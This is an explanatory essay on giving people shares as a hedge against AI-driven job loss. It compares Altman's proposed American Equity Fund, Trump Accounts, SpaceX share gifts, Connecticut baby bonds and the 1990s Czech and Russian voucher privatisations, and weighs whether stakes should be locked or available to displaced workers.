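It also differs from a basic income, which is a regular payment from the government to everyone. A $10,000 stake that pays out 5% a year initially provides the same income as a basic income of $500 a year. If share prices and payouts double, the stake is worth $20,000 and pays $1,000 a year, while the basic income is still $500. The basic income is safer in a crash, but a legislature can end it by refusing to fund it, whereas ending a stake would require taking people's property.

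| | Who holds title | Who votes | Who may sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | The state | The fund's managers | The fund's managers |
| Universal equity stake | Each person | Each person, or the company that runs their index fund | Each person, once any lock ends |
| Basic income | Nobody, as there are no assets | Nobody | Nobody |

Giving people a stake lets them own shares without having to save. How well the stake protects them against displacement depends on the shares in it, and it is uncertain whether shares rise when AI displaces workers.

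### The American Equity Fund

Sam Altman proposed the best-known scheme of this kind in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), an essay that expects AI to push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. An American Equity Fund would collect 2.5% of the market value of large companies each year, payable in shares, and 2.5% of the value of all private land, payable in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of both shares and cash. Altman estimated that it would reach $13,500 a year within a decade:

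payment = 2.5% × 0.85 × (value of companies + value of land) / number of adults

In 2021 Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double. The factor of 0.85 allows for a 15% fall in their value because of the tax. The formula gives $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

Since the essay appeared, the S&P 500 has risen by about 85%, and smaller companies have probably risen less, so Altman's $50 trillion of company value would now be roughly $90 trillion. If land has risen by 40%, about as much as house prices, it is worth $42 trillion. For today's 267 million adults, the formula gives about $10,500 a year each, with $7,200 in shares and $3,300 in cash. *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had 13.58 billion shares at $127.44 each in late November. A 2.5% levy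 on SpaceX alone would give each adult about 1.3 shares, worth $162.

The 15% fall looks too small. Suppose investors want to earn 5% a year and pay $100 for a share that pays out $3, with payouts growing 2% a year. If the levy takes 2.5% of their holding every year, the share has to pay out 5.5% of its price for them to earn the same, so the price falls to about $55. Applying that 45% drop to land as well cuts the yearly payment to $6,700. Prices would fall less if investors accepted lower returns, as they might if they had few untaxed alternatives.

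The payment works partly as a hedge. If AI doubles the value of companies but not of land, it rises from the estimated $10,500 to about $17,700, which covers 59% of the loss for the worker who loses $30,000 a year. If a bust halves the value of companies, the payment falls to $6,900.

People who already own shares or land would pay for this. Someone with $52,000 in an index fund would give up about $1,300 of it each year, far less than they would receive. A homeowner whose land is worth $150,000 would owe $3,750 a year in cash, even after losing their job, and would have to sell some of the distributed shares to pay it.

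Altman would let people sell those shares immediately, but not sell or borrow against future distributions. A lender therefore couldn't offer someone $20,000 today for the next 20 years of payments. The rule protects people from giving up the whole stake in one bad decision, but it stops a displaced worker from raising a large sum to retrain.

OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would instead pay its returns directly to citizens, as Fortune describes, so they would receive money but not shares.

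### Trump Accounts

The United States already gives some children a stake. The 2025 tax law created Trump Accounts, individual retirement accounts for children. Contributions began on 4 July 2026. The government deposits $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 to 2028. Parents, relatives and donors can add money, and employers can contribute up to $2,500 a year, according to PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on workplace pensions.

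The IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026) limits trustees to funds that track the S&P 500 or another broad index of mainly American companies. The funds can't specialise in one industry, borrow to magnify returns or charge more than 0.1% a year. These limits rule out options, leveraged funds and frequent trading in single companies' shares, which cost many individual traders money.

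The limits last until the end of the year in which the child turns 17. Until then, families can generally withdraw money only to move it to another account or after the child's death, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Proposes First Operational Rules for 'Trump Accounts'*. From the following January, ordinary IRA rules apply. The owner can invest in almost anything and withdraw at any time, but usually owes income tax on the gains and, as with a 401(k), a 10% penalty on early withdrawals. The penalty doesn't apply to withdrawals for college costs or up to $10,000 for a first home, but it does apply to withdrawals for rent after losing a job.

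The government projects that the $1,000 could grow to $6,000 by age 18, according to 401k Specialist's *4 Million Children Signed Up for Trump Accounts*. That requires a return of about 10.5% a year before inflation. The table compares this projection with returns after inflation. In the rows that include yearly deposits, the deposits rise with prices.

| Yearly return | $1,000 alone | With $250 more each year | With $5,000 more each year |
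|---|---|---|---|
| 4% after inflation | $2,000 | $8,700 | $135,400 |
| 6.6% after inflation | $3,200 | $11,900 | $177,600 |
| 10.5% before inflation (government projection) | $6,000 | $19,000 | $271,000 |

Even at the historical return of 6.6%, the government's deposit would replace about five weeks of the lost pay in the earlier example. Nobody can spend it before 2043. Family deposits make far more difference, but the families that can save $5,000 a year for a child need the help least.

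### Who has claimed the money

The Treasury automatically enrolled 60 million children in Trump Accounts on 1 October 2026 (Greene, 2026, *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts*). Parents had already opened about 10 million accounts, so almost every American child with a Social Security number now has one. But a parent still has to claim the account and apply separately for the $1,000. Parents claimed fewer than 1% of the 60 million new accounts in the first week (Paudel, 2026, *60 million children got Trump Accounts*).

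By early December, about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). In a September survey, 55% of eligible parents knew about the accounts and 5% had opened one. Maine's Alfond Grant, a private gift to newborns' college savings, reached about 40% of families when they had to apply, and the foundation later made the gift automatic.

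Experts warned in InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (2026) that poorer families may miss out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that 86% of participants came from families earning less than $200,000 a year (Gore, 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*). Most American families earn less than that, so the figure does little to show whether the poorest are signing up.

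Donors can put money in a child's account before a parent does anything (FitzGerald, 2026, *Does Your Child Have A Share Of The $6 Billion Sitting Unclaimed*). Michael and Susan Dell pledged $250 to each of 25 million children aged ten and under who were born too early for the $1,000 federal deposit and live in areas where the median income is below $150,000. Dell said in late November that families had yet to claim over 90% of the $6.25 billion (Primack, 2026, *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*). The federal deposit requires a parent to apply, so children whose parents never do would get the Dells' money but not the government's.

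Total deposits in Trump Accounts had passed $9 billion by 24 November, including $1 billion from family and friends, according to Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026). More than 27 million accounts hold that money, an average of about $330 each.

### A share of SpaceX for every child

SpaceX has promised one new share to each active account, and Elon Musk has promised to match it. Two shares were worth about $255 in late November. If all 70 million accounts qualified, the gift would cost nearly $18 billion, but SpaceX hasn't said whether unclaimed accounts count. SpaceX's new shares would then reduce every existing shareholder's stake by about 0.5%, including the stakes of savers who own SpaceX through a fund. Musk would still control about 82% of the votes, so the children, like Anthropic's public shareholders, would have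 no real say in how the company is run.

These gifts of shares are exempt from the accounts' limit to index funds. Families can't refuse the shares, and generally can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first, according to *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026). The Treasury says the reason is that donors hope families will "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation". The rule also protects donors from a wave of selling that could lower the share price.

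SpaceX's share price fell about 13% between 16 October and 25 November, from $146.03 to $127.44. A diversified fund would spread that risk, but the rule makes every child keep the shares. A lawyer quoted by Almazora thinks a court could treat the forced holding as an investment the law doesn't allow. Two shares are a small holding, but Musk says he will give another share every year.

### Baby bonds

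Baby bonds are public investments that a government makes at birth for children from poor families, who gain access to the money as adults. The economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity popularised the idea in the United States. Connecticut runs the first state programme. It automatically invests $3,200 for each child born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by HUSKY, the state's public health insurance for people on low incomes.

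The state treasurer invests the money in a pooled trust. Between the ages of 18 and 30, the recipient can claim it if they live in Connecticut and have completed a course in personal finance. They can use it for education or job training, a home or a business in the state, or retirement savings. Connecticut expects each claim to be worth about $11,000 to $24,000, depending on the recipient's age when they claim, which implies a return of around 7% a year before inflation.

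A 25-year-old whose first career disappears could use the money to retrain but not to pay rent while searching for a job. Pooling the money protects recipients from their own trading mistakes, and automatic enrolment reaches families who would never have applied. But the oldest recipients won't turn 18 until July 2041, so nobody yet knows how they will use the money. Many of their parents are in low-paid work now, and the parents receive no money themselves.

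### What Czechs and Russians did with their vouchers

When governments in Eastern Europe privatised thousands of state companies in the 1990s, they gave adults stakes in them. In Czechoslovakia, an adult could pay 1,035 koruna, about a week's wages, for a book of 1,000 points and use the points to bid for shares. About 8.5 million people took part in the first round in 1992, and about six million Czechs joined a second round after the country split. In the first round, the average participant received shares with a book value of about 35,000 koruna, more than seven months' wages, although many of the shares sold for much less on the market.

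Control became concentrated almost immediately, mostly without people selling their stakes. People knew little about which companies were worth owning, so they gave about 70% of the first round's points to investment funds. Around a dozen groups of funds received more than half of all the points. One group belonged to Viktor Kožený, a young Harvard graduate whose advertisements promised people ten times their 1,035 koruna after a year and a day. Several others belonged to banks in which the state was still a large shareholder.

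Some managers then sold companies' assets cheaply to businesses they owned. Czechs called this tunnelling, and Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000) used the word as the title of *Tunneling*, their paper on how controlling shareholders take wealth from everyone else. The Czech Republic had no securities commission until 1998. By the end of the decade, a single owner typically held about half the shares in a privatised company. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court convicted him of fraud in his absence in 2010.

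Russia let people sell their stakes at once. From October 1992 the government offered every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, and it printed nearly 150 million. Holders could swap the voucher for shares, put it into a fund or sell it on the street. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, wiping out most families' savings, so many people needed cash. People sold roughly a quarter of the vouchers, for as little as $4 each in 1993 and about $20 by the middle of 1994. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1995), two of whom had advised the Russian government, calculated in *Privatizing Russia* that voucher prices implied a total value of under $12 billion for Russian industry.

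About 40 million Russians owned shares in companies or funds by mid-1994. Many had shares in their employer, because managers and workers could usually buy 51% of a company between them. Managers then bought out the workers, sometimes pressuring them to sell by delaying their pay or threatening to dismiss them. Several hundred voucher funds also opened, and many disappeared with people's money.

The public's sales were only one reason that a few people came to own so much. In 1995 and 1996, banks lent the government money against its remaining shares in large oil and metal companies. When the government didn't repay the loans, the banks got the shares cheaply in auctions that they ran themselves. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) found that 22 business groups accounted for about 40% of sales in the industries it covered.

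A ban on selling would have kept vouchers in the hands of Russians who needed money for food, but it would not have stopped the bank auctions. It would have helped the Czechs even less, because they lost control to the managers of funds they still owned. The Czechs needed low-fee funds that hold the whole market and a regulator to stop theft, and Trump Accounts have both.

Sellers would probably also get fairer prices today. A Russian selling a voucher in 1993 had no company accounts to read and few buyers to compare, while an American selling SpaceX shares would get a public price within seconds. But people short of money would still sell first. If everyone sold their distributions from Altman's fund, the public would transfer a stake of about 22% in American companies over ten years, mostly to people rich enough to buy it.

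### Locking the stake or letting people use it

Suppose every American adult receives a $20,000 stake in an index fund. A 30-year-old who keeps it until 60 would have about $86,000 if it grows 5% a year. If AI cuts their pay by $2,500 a month at 35, they can't use a stake that is locked until 60. With a stake they can sell, the original $20,000 would replace the lost pay for eight months, provided they haven't already spent it.

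In 2020 Australia let people whose income had suffered in the pandemic withdraw up to A$20,000 from their otherwise locked pensions. They applied online and didn't have to prove their loss beforehand. About three million people withdrew roughly A$36 billion, an average of A$12,000 each. The money helped many people who had lost work, but many emptied their accounts, and those who sold near the bottom of the market missed the recovery.

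A narrower rule could release the money in instalments to anyone who qualifies for unemployment benefit. Paying out the $20,000 over 24 months would give the worker about $830 a month, a third of the lost pay. But graduates who have never had a job and freelance translators whose rates have halved often can't claim unemployment benefit. Letting everyone withdraw 5% a year for any reason would include both groups, but $1,000 a year is only a thirtieth of the worker's lost pay.

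Instalments also force people to sell shares in a slump. If the fund had halved in value, the worker would receive only about $415 a month. Keeping some of the account in government bonds would make the payments steadier but shrink the gain if shares rose with displacement.

Locks also restrict poor workers more than people who can spend other savings or borrow against a house. And when locks are long, people forget what they own. Britain gave children born from September 2002 to January 2011 a Child Trust Fund, usually with £250 from the government, and let them spend it at 18. In 2024, about 670,000 people aged 18 to 22 still hadn't claimed accounts worth about £2,200 on average.

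The strongest argument for locking a stake is that people can easily sell their future distributions or savings cheaply to someone who offers cash today. But displaced workers need cash right away, so a stake meant as a hedge should unlock when income falls, even if some owners then make bad decisions. A stake meant to reduce inequality between generations can stay locked for longer.

### Which stakes could help a displaced worker

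| Scheme | Size per person | When people can use it | People already at work | Protection from poor trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund | $6,700 to $10,500 a year | Every year | Included | Little, except for future payments |
| Trump Accounts, federal deposit | $2,000 to $3,200 at 18, after inflation | From 2043 | Excluded | Strong until 18, weak afterwards |
| Connecticut baby bonds | $11,000 to $24,000, before inflation | From 2041 | Excluded | Strong, as the state invests the money |
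| Czech vouchers | Over seven months' wages on paper | Within a year or so | Included | Almost none |
| Russian vouchers | About $4 to $20 if sold | At once | Included | None |

Giving 267 million adults the $20,000 stake would cost about $5.3 trillion, roughly a sixth of annual US economic output. Extending the $1,000 deposit to adults would cost only $267 billion, but each person would get just 12 days' worth of the lost pay. Altman's fund is the only current proposal in the table that would pay people already at work, and large taxes would fund its large payments. Congress has not adopted it.

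It could copy the best rule of Trump Accounts and put each year's shares into a broad index fund in the recipient's name. Someone who kept ten years of these deposits would have about $61,000 to $85,000, depending on how far the levy had lowered share prices and ignoring any growth in the yearly deposits. If AI then displaced them and the fund doubled, the gain would cover 25% to 35% of the $243,000 loss, compared with 21% for the median American family that owned shares in 2022. They would also keep receiving the yearly payment, whereas someone who had sold the shares each year to pay the rent would have only that payment.
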